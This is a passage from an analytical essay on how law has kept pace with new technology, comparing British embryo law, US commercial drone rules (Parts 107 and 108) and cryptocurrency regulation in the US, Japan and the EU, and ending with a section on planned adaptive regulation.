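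The act's definition of an embryo, "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", caused more trouble. Cloning, which produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, involves no fertilisation, because scientists move the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. An anti-abortion group argued that the act therefore did not cover cloned human embryos, and on 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed. By 4 December, Parliament had passed an emergency act making it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. Higher courts later reversed the ruling, reasoning that Parliament had meant to protect embryos however they were made. Judges could therefore have closed the gap without the emergency act, but not before 2002.

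An act of 2008 rewrote the definition of an embryo and let ministers extend it as science developed. It also let them approve techniques that replace a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Parliament voted for regulations on this in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the birth of eight children after the treatment. Since 2008 scientists have also learned to grow structures resembling embryos from stem cells, without egg or sperm, and the act does not clearly cover these. In 2024 British researchers adopted a voluntary code for them, much as doctors had done for IVF in 1985.

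### Lateness and rigidity

| | Recombinant DNA (US) | Modified crops (US) | IVF (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working demonstration | 1973 | 1983 | 1978 |
| First wide commercial use | 1982 (human insulin) | 1996 (soybeans) | Mid-1980s |
| First legal response of any kind | 1976 (NIH guidelines) | 1986 (Coordinated Framework) | 1982 (Warnock committee appointed) |
| First binding tailored law | 1977 (Cambridge ordinance) | 1987 (APHIS rule) | 1990 |

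Some of these entries give the law generous credit. The Cambridge ordinance bound one city, an inquiry is barely a legal response, and the 1987 rule depended on older statutes. Even so, legal rules covered recombinant DNA and modified crops years before their products reached the market. Only IVF fits the usual complaint that law lags behind technology. Parliament legislated roughly five years after IVF came into common use, and it would probably have passed a worse law if it had acted sooner.

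The law's larger fault was rigidity, most clearly for crops. The American pest rule and the European exemption for old methods each made legal duties depend on how a plant was made, based on the methods used around 1990. Neither government managed to update its rules when the methods changed, and the cost of passing the reviews, which may have favoured the largest seed companies, remained. Nobody knows how many useful plants went undeveloped as a result. There is clearer evidence that the rules sorted plants badly, since a randomly mutated crop and an edited one could carry the same change and be regulated differently.

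NIH revised its guidelines within three years, while USDA's revision took 16 years and then failed in court. The form of the rules explains part of the difference, because NIH needed no statute and faced no powerful opponents in court over each change. But the people the guidelines governed also largely agreed about the evidence. On crops, farmers, seed companies, grain exporters, environmental groups and consumers wanted different things, as did national governments in Europe. A simpler procedure would have let officials act sooner, but it would not have settled which group should get its way.

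## Why did rules for commercial drones take so long?

In February 2007 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that nobody could fly a drone for business without its approval. It gave almost no approvals until September 2014, and its first general rule for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016. The law on commercial drones started as a ban that took years to lift, whereas British doctors practised IVF for years before Parliament wrote rules for it.

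### Advice for hobbyists, a ban for businesses

In 1981 the FAA published voluntary guidelines advising people who flew radio-controlled model aircraft to stay below 400 feet, keep away from populated areas and give way to full-sized aircraft. Photographers who later fitted cameras to small aircraft argued that these guidelines covered them too.

Marshall (2016), in *What a Long Strange Trip It's Been*, an essay on the FAA's drone policies, notes that no federal statute or regulation mentioned unmanned aircraft until 2012. The FAA's view was that existing law already covered drones, because they were aircraft and every aircraft except a hobbyist's model required approval. Under the 2007 notice, a public body such as a police force could apply for a certificate to fly. A company could get an experimental certificate for research, training or marketing, but not for paid work, so a business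 that wanted to sell aerial photographs had, in practice, no approval to apply for.

The ban depended on why someone was flying and hardly at all on how dangerous the flight was. In 2014 the FAA explained that people could use a drone to check whether crops they grew for their own enjoyment needed water, but a farmer could not do the same for crops grown for sale.

### The Pirker case

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, flew a small foam aircraft around the University of Virginia to film a promotional video. The FAA sought a $10,000 penalty under an old regulation against operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly. It alleged that he had flown under a crane, through a tunnel with traffic, and straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge.

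Pirker replied that the FAA had always treated model aircraft as outside its regulations. He argued that the 2007 notice could not change that because it was a policy statement, issued without public comment. In March 2014 a judge at the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals against FAA penalties, agreed and dismissed the case. He observed that the FAA's reading would extend the regulations to a paper aeroplane. The FAA appealed, and in November the full board reversed the decision because the statute defined an aircraft as any device used for flight in the air, with no exception for small or unmanned ones. The board sent the case back to the judge to decide whether the flight had been reckless, and Pirker settled for $1,100 without admitting the charges.

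This is the uncertainty Bennett Moses describes, and it took three years from the flight to resolve. Even then, the board settled only that the rule against reckless flying applied to drones. It did not decide whether the FAA could forbid a careful flight for being commercial. The case partly supports Dickinson's view that existing law can handle new tools, since the FAA could punish dangerous flying without a new rule. But a penalty comes after a dangerous flight, and aviation regulators try to prevent collisions that could kill everyone on an airliner.

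### Deadlines, exemptions and Part 107

In February 2012, before the Pirker case was over, Congress passed an act that gave the FAA 17 tasks with deadlines. They included a final rule on small drones by 14 August 2014 and the safe integration of civil drones into American airspace by 30 September 2015. The FAA missed both deadlines.

Carey's *The Story Behind Part 107, the Small UAS Rule* traces attempts to draft a rule back to about 2003, but the proposal did not appear until February 2015. In 2008 the FAA appointed a committee from industry, universities and government, which reported in April 2009. Marshall, citing a former head of the FAA's drone office, dates the internal work on the proposal to 2011. The draft then had to satisfy five executive orders and several statutes on matters such as paperwork and small businesses, and other agencies and the White House had to review it. The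 FAA also asked a standards body, ASTM International, to write technical standards to go with the rule. But the FAA's restrictions on private contacts during rulemaking stopped it from telling ASTM what the rule would contain, and the proposal did not mention the standards.

The FAA received more than 4,500 comments and issued the final rule in June 2016. Timing the rule from proposal to final version gives 16 months and leaves out the eight years between the 2007 notice and the proposal. Pierce's complaint that most measurements start too late applies to this case.

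While it worked on the rule, the FAA began lifting the ban one company at a time. Section 333 of the 2012 act let the government approve certain drones before the rule was ready. In September 2014 the FAA granted the first six exemptions, to film and television companies. An operator also needed a certificate for the airspace, which could take 60 days to get, and a pilot licensed to fly manned aircraft. In March 2015 the FAA gave every exemption holder blanket permission for daytime flights below 200 feet and within the pilot's sight. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 548 exemptions by 9 June. Marshall put the total above 1,500 some months later.

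The general rule, known as Part 107, replaced this system for most small operators on 29 August 2016. It let anyone who passed a written test fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds for business, in daylight, within sight, normally no higher than 400 feet, and not over bystanders. The FAA could waive most of these limits for a particular operator. The drone did not need an airworthiness certificate.

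The FAA could also write a rule within weeks, but one it wrote in 2015 conflicted with a statute only three years old. Reports of drones flying where they should not had risen from three in February and March 2014 to 97 in the same months of 2015. As McNabb (2016) recounts in *When Will Small UAS Rule be Published?*, the FAA announced a registration scheme for recreational drones on 19 October 2015 and had it running about two months later. It did so by skipping the usual proposal. The 2012 act had forbidden new FAA rules on model aircraft that hobbyists flew under a recognised club's guidelines, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the scheme for those aircraft. Congress restored it that December.

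### Beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 still banned the most valuable flights, those that go beyond the pilot's sight, such as delivering parcels or following a pipeline for miles. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) adds emergency response to the uses that a general rule could allow. Without such a rule, operators have had to ask for a waiver and explain how their drones will detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA was again granting exceptions one applicant at a time, and it had approved more than 1,000 of these waivers by December 2025.

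The FAA has also run trials through its BEYOND programme, which began in 2020 and worked with state, local and tribal governments on flights beyond the pilot's sight. The first phase ended in 2025 after identifying more challenges, and a second will study airports, controlled airspace and flights across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*). The FAA announced the second phase on 27 August 2026, with room for up to eight new participants (AirPro News, 2026, *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration*).

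Work on a general rule began in 2021 with another committee, which reported in March 2022. In May 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a rule and 16 months from the proposal to finish it. The FAA published its proposal, Part 108, on 7 August 2025, a month after the date President Trump had set in an executive order. It reopened comments on right-of-way rules in January 2026 and sent the final version to the White House for review on 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The rule was still under review on 8 December, the day after Congress's deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

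| Task | Congress's deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Final rule for small drones (Part 107) | 14 August 2014 | 22 months late |
| Proposed rule for flights beyond sight (Part 108) | 16 September 2024 | Nearly 11 months late |
| Final rule for flights beyond sight | 7 December 2026 | Missed |

Part 108 would replace most waivers with a standing permit or certificate, depending on the risk of the operation. A companion rule, Part 146, would cover companies that supply drone operators with traffic information.

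### How drones avoid other aircraft

GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (February 2026) explains why drones have difficulty avoiding collisions. Many manned aircraft carry ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts their position, height and speed at least once a second. Most waivers rely on the drone or its operator receiving these signals. But gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters don't have to broadcast, and military and police aircraft may switch the equipment off. Hills also block the signal at low altitude. Drones are generally not allowed to use ADS-B Out themselves, because so many transmitters could overload the frequencies.

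The alternatives have weaknesses too. Cameras can confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar has a short range and is hard to move. Pilots' groups told GAO that a drone should listen for broadcasts and carry a second sensor. A drone company objected that the extra weight would make a collision more dangerous.

In the long term, the FAA plans a system in which every aircraft, including every drone, shares its location electronically, with the first parts in service by about 2035. GAO found that the FAA had not decided who would build what, and its plan listed no milestones for drone collision avoidance after 2026. Officials said they had limited resources and had spent them on the new rule and waivers. GAO recommended that the FAA set roles, costs and technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

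The dispute over Part 108 is partly about who should have to make up for these gaps. Under Part 107, a drone must yield to every other aircraft. The proposal would make a manned aircraft that was not broadcasting its position yield to drones, except around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants to keep the current right-of-way rules and require drones to detect every aircraft. It has a good point, because small drones are hard to see from a cockpit and a pilot may not know one is there.

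The FAA hopes pilots will buy a cheap portable beacon to keep their right of way. It already has a standard for a simpler beacon, but no manufacturer has made one, partly because of the cost. Some pilots also fear the authorities would use their broadcasts to enforce noise rules. More time might produce a better beacon, but someone would still have to decide whether glider pilots should have to carry one so that companies can deliver parcels by drone.

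### Countries that acted earlier

GAO's 2015 report compared the United States with Canada, Australia, France and Britain, which already had drone regulations. Canada's dated from 1996 and Australia's from 2002. Japan had allowed unmanned aircraft to spray crops since the 1980s. France had about 3,600 commercial operators in 2014, which was roughly thirty times as many, relative to population, as the United States had exemptions in June 2015. Britain had 483 operators in early 2015. Australia had only a little over 200 after 13 years of regulation, so an early rule did not guarantee a large industry.

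The early regulations were often narrower than they sound. Canada's required a special certificate for each operation or set of operations, much like an American exemption. The important difference was that Canadian officials could approve operations in 1996, while American businesses had to wait until 2014.

Hardly any of the early rules lasted in their original form:

- Canada exempted many small drones from its certificate in 2014. It replaced that system in 2019 with registration and pilot certificates, and in November 2025 it began allowing lower-risk flights beyond the pilot's sight without individual approval.
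- Australia dropped its operator's certificate for commercial drones under two kilograms in 2016.
- France's national rules gave way at the end of 2020 to an EU regulation that sorts flights into three levels of risk. Britain kept its own version of that regulation after leaving the EU.

These governments revised their rules while companies kept flying, so the early rules were useful even though they did not last. Part 107 has also changed, and since 2021 it has allowed night flights and some flights over people without a waiver.

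Countries that began with a ban or with no general drone law wrote rules at different speeds. In April 2015 officials in Tokyo found a drone carrying radioactive sand on the roof of the prime minister's office, and Japan had a general drone law in force by December. India banned civilian drones in 2014, lifted the ban in 2018, and then rewrote its rules twice in 2021.

GAO's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) found that the United States and the five countries it compared allowed drone flights beyond the pilot's sight only under special conditions, for example case by case in airspace closed to other aircraft. Rwanda had moved sooner, and the American company Zipline began delivering blood there by drone in October 2016. But Rwanda has very little air traffic compared with the United States. In 2015 the United States had more than 300,000 private and business aircraft, compared with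 about 20,000 in Britain and 8,400 in Australia.

### The four dates

| | Small drones within sight (US) | Drones beyond sight (US) |
|---|---|---|
| First working demonstration | 1987 (Yamaha's crop-spraying helicopter, in Japan) | 1998 (a weather drone crosses the Atlantic) |
| First wide commercial use | 2015 (exemptions) | Not yet |
| First legal response of any kind | 2007 (FAA notice) | 2012 (Congress orders a plan for flights in the Arctic) |
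| First binding tailored law | 2016 (Part 107) | None by 8 December 2026 |

Part 107 took nine and a half years, measured from the 2007 notice. It looks only a year late if measured from the start of wide commercial use, which is usually the fairest starting point. That is misleading here because the ban itself held back commercial use until the exemptions. The French figures suggest that many American companies would have been flying drones by 2014 if the law had let them.

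### Which explanation fits

The speed of the technology explains little of the delay. Cheap camera drones spread quickly from about 2012, but the FAA had been trying to write a rule since about 2003. The conditions in Part 107 concern weight, height, daylight and what a pilot can see, and a committee could have written them in 2009. The height limit is the same one the FAA recommended to hobbyists in 1981.

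The need for proof of safety better explains the delay for flights beyond the pilot's sight, where no sensor yet detects every aircraft reliably. For flights within sight, the FAA waited for years without collecting much evidence, and a ban itself prevents the flights that would show whether it is needed. The FAA opened six test sites in 2014 but gave them no money, and it believed the law barred it from telling unfunded sites what to study. By March 2015, five of the sites had conducted about 195 flights in total, while Amazon was testing drones in Canada and elsewhere. In 2016 the FAA raised the ceiling for exempted flights from 200 to 400 feet, partly because nobody had reported a near-collision with an authorised commercial drone. But GAO's 2018 report found that the FAA usually could not identify the drone in such reports, so the lack of reports involving authorised drones proved little.

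Agency priorities explain more of the delay. Once Congress and the industry pressed it, the FAA went from six exemptions to 548 in nine months. AVweb's *GAO Urges FAA To Develop Proper Drone Integration Plan* describes an earlier GAO report that criticised the FAA's slow progress and lack of an overall strategy. Companies also complained of conflicting interpretations of the FAA's rules. The FAA's incentives probably mattered too, because people would blame it if an approved drone brought down an airliner, but few notice the inspections and photographs that a ban prevents.

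Objections from other airspace users matter most for Part 108, since the FAA reopened comments specifically to deal with them. The last delay is political review. The FAA sent its final rule to the White House almost five months before the deadline, but the review ran past that date. The White House is unlikely to oppose the rule in principle, because Trump's order called for one, but the public cannot see what the reviewers are disputing. Even so, the review accounts for only five months of the five and a half years since the FAA appointed its second committee. Until it ends, companies still have to apply for individual permission to fly a drone along a pipeline beyond its pilot's sight.

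## Did financial law lag behind cryptocurrency?

Bitcoin began operating in January 2009, and nobody needed a regulator's permission to use it. Cryptocurrency companies could open before learning which laws they were breaking, whereas drone companies in those years had to wait for the law to allow their business. American officials began applying existing law to cryptocurrency companies in 2013. Congress did not pass a statute devoted to any kind of cryptocurrency until July 2025, and as of early December 2026 it still had not passed a general law on cryptocurrency trading.

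A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can pass to one another without a bank, because many computers keep copies of the same ledger and agree on who owns what. An exchange is a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money or other tokens, and most exchanges also hold their customers' coins. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to keep its price fixed, usually at one dollar, normally by holding dollars or government debt and redeeming the coins on request.

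| | United States | Japan | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working demonstration | 2009 | 2009 | 2009 |
| First wide commercial use | 2013 | 2013 | 2013 |
| First legal response of any kind | 2013 (Treasury guidance) | 2014 (cabinet statement) | 2013 (banking regulator's warning) |
| First binding tailored law | 2015 (New York); 2025 (federal) | 2016 | 2018 (money laundering); 2023 (general) |

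The second row is debatable. Bitcoin first passed $1,000 in 2013, when anyone with an internet connection could open an account at an exchange, but most ordinary savers took no interest until the 2017 boom. The federal date leaves out a 2021 provision on tax reporting. Counting from 2013, New York took two years to adopt tailored law, Japan three, the EU five and Congress 12. All four faced the same technology at the same time, so its speed cannot explain the differences.

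### The first responses

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces American money-laundering rules, acted first. In guidance of March 2013, FinCEN (2013) explained that its rules already covered anyone who accepts "value that substitutes for currency" from one person and transmits it to another. It made no distinction between real money and virtual currency that people can exchange for it. The guidance sorted people into three groups:

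- A user, who obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services, has no duties.
- An exchanger, whose business is swapping virtual currency for money or for other virtual currency, must register, keep records and report to the bureau.
- An administrator, who issues a virtual currency and can withdraw it from circulation, has the same duties as an exchanger.

Bitcoin has no administrator, so the duties fell mainly on exchanges. The law firm Perkins Coie read the guidance as an apparent attempt to fill a gap, since the rules on prepaid payment products did not cover a currency with no company behind it. The guidance clumsily treated people who created new bitcoins on their own computers as users if they spent them but as money transmitters if they sold them for dollars. FinCEN narrowed this rule within a year. Like the FAA's 2007 notice on drones, the guidance applied an old rule without public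 comment, but it gave companies a way to comply.

The guidance did nothing to keep customers' coins safe. In February 2014 Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, filed for bankruptcy. It said it had lost about 850,000 bitcoins, then worth nearly $500 million, although it later found 200,000 of them. Creditors waited ten years for their first repayments in coins.

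New York's financial regulator proposed a licence for virtual currency companies in July 2014 and adopted it in June 2015. A company needs this licence, known as the BitLicense, to hold, transmit, exchange or issue virtual currency as a business involving New Yorkers. Shops that accept bitcoin and people who only invest in it are exempt. A licensed company must hold the same type and amount of currency that it owes its customers, and may not sell or lend it. It must also run a cybersecurity programme, file quarterly accounts and get approval before launching a materially new product. The regulator granted the first licence in September 2015, but Coinbase, a large American exchange, did not get one until January 2017. Several smaller companies left the state instead.

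Japan's cabinet responded to the Mt. Gox collapse by stating that bitcoin was not a currency, and the governing party at first preferred self-regulation. In May 2016 parliament passed a law that took effect in April 2017. It required exchanges to register with the Financial Services Agency, hold at least ¥10 million in capital, check customers' identities, submit to audits and keep customers' assets separate from their own.

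Exchanges that were already open could keep operating while the agency considered their applications. Coincheck applied in September 2017 and then advertised on television while its application was pending. In January 2018, thieves stole tokens from it worth about ¥58 billion, or $530 million. Coincheck had kept the tokens in a wallet connected to the internet rather than offline. It repaid about 260,000 customers from its own funds, but at less than the tokens' value at the time of the theft.

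The law was therefore in force, but it let an exchange take on customers without having passed the agency's checks, and it left the method of storage largely to the company. The agency inspected the other exchanges and suspended some of them. A 2019 amendment and its regulations required exchanges to keep at least 95% of customers' coins offline and to back the rest with their own coins. Engineers could have suggested this rule after the first large theft, but Japan wrote it only after the second, in a little over a year.

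### The Howey test

From 2016 many companies raised money by selling new tokens to the public. An American company that offers securities to the public must normally register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and disclose its finances. The Securities Act of 1933 counts shares, bonds and other familiar investments as securities, along with the vaguer category of "investment contract".

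The Supreme Court defined "investment contract" in 1946, in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* The Howey company sold strips of a Florida orange grove, mostly to people from other states who knew nothing about farming. Most buyers hired a sister company to grow and sell the fruit, and took a share of the profits. The Court held that they had bought investment contracts rather than just land.

In September 2020, a federal judge in New York applied the test's four elements to Kik, a Canadian messaging company that had raised about $100 million in 2017 by selling a token called Kin.

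1. There must be an investment of money. Buyers paid in dollars or in ether, another cryptocurrency, and Kik did not dispute this element.
2. The money must go into a common enterprise, which means that the buyers' fortunes are tied together. Kik pooled the proceeds and spent them on building a network of services that would accept Kin, so every holder gained or lost with the network.
3. Buyers must expect a profit. Kik argued that people wanted Kin to spend it. But there was almost nothing to spend it on at the start, and the chief executive had told audiences that the supply was limited and the price would rise with demand.
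4. The profit must come from the efforts of others. The 1946 opinion said "solely" from those efforts, but later courts relaxed this. Kik had promised to build the network, and without that work Kin would have been worth little.

The sale met all four elements, and Kik paid a $5 million penalty. Bitcoin fails the test, because its buyers do not rely on the work of any company. The SEC has long accepted this, so its rules do not cover an exchange that trades only bitcoin.

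Kik had warning before its public sale, because the SEC had published a report on the DAO seven weeks earlier, in July 2017. The DAO was an investment fund that ran on software and had no managers. In 2016 it sold tokens for ether worth about $150 million. Token holders were to vote on which projects to finance and share the returns, but an attacker exploited a flaw in the code and diverted about a third of the ether.

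The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities, although the holders' votes made the fourth element harder to establish. It reasoned that holders had little real control because people chosen by the founders decided which proposals reached a vote, and the holders were scattered and mostly anonymous. It brought no charges and used the case to tell others that securities law applied whether a company or a computer program issued the tokens.

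### Fair warning or guesswork

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, maintained that most tokens were securities and that the rules were clear. The test's history partly supports him. Congress chose an open-ended term, and the Court read it broadly so that promoters could not escape the law by inventing new schemes. In August 2013 a federal judge in Texas held, in a Ponzi scheme case, that investing bitcoins counts as investing money. The SEC won against Kik and also against the messaging company Telegram, which returned most of the $1.7 billion it had raised.

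The case against Ripple, an American payments company, shows why firms complained. Ripple had been selling a token called XRP since 2013, and the SEC sued it in December 2020. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple's direct sales to institutions, worth about $729 million, were investment contracts, but that its sales to the public through exchanges were not. She reasoned that buyers on an exchange could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to another seller, so they could not have been relying on Ripple to invest it.

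The judge's ruling meant that securities law protected wealthy institutions but not ordinary buyers. Within three weeks, another judge in the same courthouse declined to follow her distinction. Both sides in the first case dropped their appeals in 2025, so no higher court has resolved the disagreement.

A company selling one token could work out its position with a lawyer, but an exchange that listed 200 tokens needed to know whether each one was a security, and the SEC did not answer consistently. In 2018 a senior SEC official said that sales of ether were not securities transactions, because nobody was in charge of its network any longer. In 2023 Gensler declined to tell Congress whether ether was a security. Coinbase asked the SEC in 2022 to write rules for crypto. The SEC refused, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court held that it had not adequately explained why.

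The law professors Abramowicz and Duffy, in *Major Technological Questions*, think courts should not stretch old law this far. They start from the "major questions doctrine", under which a statute gives an agency power over a major economic or social issue only if the statute's wording is relatively clear. They would extend the same caution to major new technologies, so courts should doubt that a general statute authorises the regulation of cryptocurrency if Congress passed it three-quarters of a century before cryptocurrency existed. Lawmakers could then gain experience with a technology before they make important decisions about it. Their proposal resembles the argument that delay has an option value, with the courts enforcing the delay.

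Cryptocurrency is a poor example for their argument. Congress could not have had tokens in mind in 1933, but it chose to cover investments that nobody had yet devised, and a token sale like Kik's differs from the sale of orange groves mainly in what the buyers receive. Their argument fits better where officials used old law to decide how exchanges should store or trade coins. It also depends on the legislature acting once it has learned enough. In 2023 and 2024, two federal judges in New York rejected versions of the major questions argument, partly because they did not think the crypto industry was important enough for the doctrine to apply. On that reasoning, an agency could regulate a small industry under an old statute and then lose that power as the industry grew.

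The old test therefore covered companies that sold tokens to finance a project, and those companies had fair warning from the 2017 report. The test was a poor guide for exchanges, and its effect depended on who ran the SEC. In June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase for operating an unregistered exchange. It dropped the case in February 2025, under a new president, although Congress had not changed the statute.

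### Europe's regulation

The European Union wrote a new law for crypto-assets instead of extending an existing one. The Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in September 2020, partly because Facebook had announced a currency called Libra the year before. Parliament approved the text in April 2023 (European Parliament, *Markets in Crypto-assets (MiCa)*, 2023).

*Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA)*, a guide by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, describes rules for crypto-assets that existing financial law does not cover. A company that offers a token to the public must publish a document describing it. Stablecoin issuers need authorisation and must hold reserves. Exchanges and firms that store coins must keep clients' assets separate from their own. They also need a licence from one member state, which is valid throughout the EU.

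MiCA has some of the faults that Dickinson expects of early legislation. It sets elaborate rules for tokens backed by a basket of currencies or other assets, which was Libra's original design. Facebook and its partners abandoned the project in January 2022, and companies have shown very little interest in issuing such tokens since. Nearly all the stablecoins that people use track the dollar.

MiCA was signed on 31 May 2023. Its stablecoin rules applied from 30 June 2024 and the rest from 30 December 2024 (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2023/1114*, 2023). Member states could let firms that were already operating legally continue for up to 18 more months. In its *Statement on the End of Transitional Periods under MiCA* (2026), ESMA warned that from 1 July any firm serving EU clients without a licence would be breaking the law and must stop. Thousands of firms missed the deadline (Hodge, *Thousands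 of crypto firms miss EU license deadline*, 2026), which probably hurt small firms most.

In late 2026 MiCA is fully in force and already under review. In May the European Commission asked the public whether the law "remains fit for purpose" (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on the functioning of EU crypto-assets rules*, 2026). It then extended the deadline for replies by a month, to 30 September (Regulation Tomorrow, *Commission extends deadline for responding to its MiCA review consultation*, 2026). MiCA requires the Commission to report on how the law is working by 30 June 2027 (Cyprus Mail, *European Commission opens public consultation on crypto asset regulation*, 2026).

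### What Congress has passed

Before 2025, American law punished stablecoin issuers who lied about their reserves but did not generally require them to hold any. In 2021 Tether, the largest issuer, paid $18.5 million to New York and $41 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, over its claims that dollars fully backed its coins. TerraUSD, a stablecoin that relied on trading with a sister token rather than on dollar reserves, collapsed in May 2022, and holders of the two tokens lost about $40 billion.

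The GENIUS Act, signed on 18 July 2025 according to Latham & Watkins' *OCC Finalizes Rule on National Trust Bank Activities* (2026), requires stablecoin issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of coins. Issuers must publish the composition of their reserves every month and may not pay interest to holders, who have first claim on the reserves if an issuer fails. The law firm Davis Polk notes that once the act takes effect, only licensed companies may issue payment stablecoins in the United States. The act takes effect on 18 January 2027, or 120 days after the main federal regulators issue their final rules, if that is sooner.

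Congress gave the regulators a year to write those rules, and PYMNTS's *OCC Races the Clock to Finish GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules* reports that they missed the deadline. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published its proposal in February (*GENIUS Act Regulations*, 2026) and announced the final version about eight months later, in October (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). That was faster than the typical federal rule, although this one covers reserves, redemption, custody, capital and the supervision of foreign issuers. The OCC left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule that it will write with the Treasury. Since 120 days from October falls in February, the January date still applies.

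The bill on everything else, the Clarity Act, has stalled. The House of Representatives passed it in July 2025. Under the bill, the SEC would keep authority over crypto sales that raise money for a project, and the CFTC would take over most of the trading. On 15 September 2026 the bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate because of Democratic opposition, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports the vote as 49 to 50.

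Critics told NPR that the industry preferred the CFTC to the SEC because the CFTC is much smaller. Industry executives denied this. A Coinbase executive called it "an abomination" that tens of millions of Americans invest in products without clear oversight, although the industry had spent years resisting the SEC. Both sides now agree that existing law is not enough, but they disagree about which law should replace it. That disagreement explains the delay better than the pace of the technology does.

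Two crypto firms concluded in a study that the Senate could pass the bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 but probably would not, according to *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu, 2026). If the Senate does not pass it by then, the bill lapses and the House will have to start again.

### FTX

FTX, based in the Bahamas, was one of the world's largest exchanges. In November 2022 its customers rushed to withdraw their money, and about $8 billion of it was missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his own trading firm use customers' deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors needed no new law, since taking customers' money is fraud whatever form the money takes. But fraud law mostly works after the money has gone, and it is harder to say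 whether any law could have prevented the loss.

FTX owned companies in several countries, so its collapse comes close to a natural experiment.

| Part of FTX | Law that applied | What happened to customers |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Japan | Registration, with customers' assets kept separate | Withdrawals reopened in February 2023 |
| LedgerX, an American derivatives exchange | Federal derivatives law, with the same separation | Their money was intact |
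| Main international exchange | Bahamian crypto law of 2020 | Repayments under the bankruptcy plan began in 2025, at November 2022 prices |

FTX valued customers' bitcoins at 2022 prices, so those customers missed a large rise in the price. The rules Japan adopted in response to two thefts worked, and so did the older American rules for derivatives. The Bahamas also had a law tailored to cryptocurrency, and its regulator registered FTX's local company in 2021. The regulator suspended that registration only after FTX had stopped paying customers. The law did not help them because nobody found out in time that the money was gone.

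In the United States, part of the problem was a gap in the law. The CFTC could prosecute fraud in the bitcoin market, but it could not make a bitcoin exchange register or show its records. This gap explains only part of the loss, because the main FTX exchange was officially closed to Americans. New York's BitLicense gave some protection, since FTX's American exchange did not have one and so could not serve New Yorkers. But Gemini, which New York had licensed, had lent customers' coins to a firm that froze withdrawals days after FTX failed. More than 200,000 customers had to wait until 2024 to get their coins back.

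Binance, the largest exchange, is a clearer case of officials being slow to enforce existing law. It began serving Americans in 2017, four years after FinCEN explained that exchanges had to register. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking American money-laundering and sanctions law and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

FTX's customers mainly lacked a rule requiring exchanges to keep customers' coins separate from their own, and a regulator that checked compliance. Senator Cynthia Lummis, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on digital assets, said in October 2026 that Democrats had rejected such protections when they voted against taking up the Clarity Act. EconoTimes points out that the Senate had not voted on the protections separately. Four years after FTX failed, no federal statute required crypto exchanges in general to keep customers' bitcoins separate.

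## Do rules with built-in review stay up to date?

The review clause in the European Union's crypto law is a simple form of adaptive regulation, which means regulation with a built-in way to revise it as evidence arrives. Adaptive regulation takes four main forms:

- In a scheduled review, officials must re-examine a rule at fixed intervals.
- Under a delegated power to amend, ministers or an agency can change parts of the law without a new statute. American health officials relaxed their guidelines on recombinant DNA this way.
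- With a temporary exemption, officials excuse some people from a rule for a set period and then decide again.
- In a supervised trial, such as a regulatory sandbox, firms test a product while the regulator watches and, in theory, learns.

A body that must review a rule does not always have the power to change it. The European Commission can report that the EU's crypto law is out of date, but only the European Parliament and the member states can amend it.

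### How rare planned adaptation is

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that keep old rules in line with new knowledge. A programme counted as "planned adaptation" if it had committed in advance to reconsidering the rule and worked systematically to produce new facts for that review. They examined 32 initiatives, most of them in environment, health and safety, and only five qualified.

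More than half failed because the researchers could not confirm that the reviews had happened or had changed anything substantial. Six were agencies' promises to review their rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm any of these. Some of the others changed rules without gathering evidence. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result.

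The five successes covered air quality, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal feed. Even five is a generous count, because the nutrition programmes only produce scientific recommendations that other bodies turn into rules, and the researchers call the medicines programme weak. But they found their cases partly by asking around, so they may have missed some.

Accidents, rather than a timetable, prompt reviews of aircraft safety rules. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates each accident and recommends changes, and the FAA decides whether to adopt them. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners and critics accused the FAA of resisting the board's advice. The board has since made more than 10,000 recommendations across all kinds of transport, and the authorities have adopted over 80% of them.

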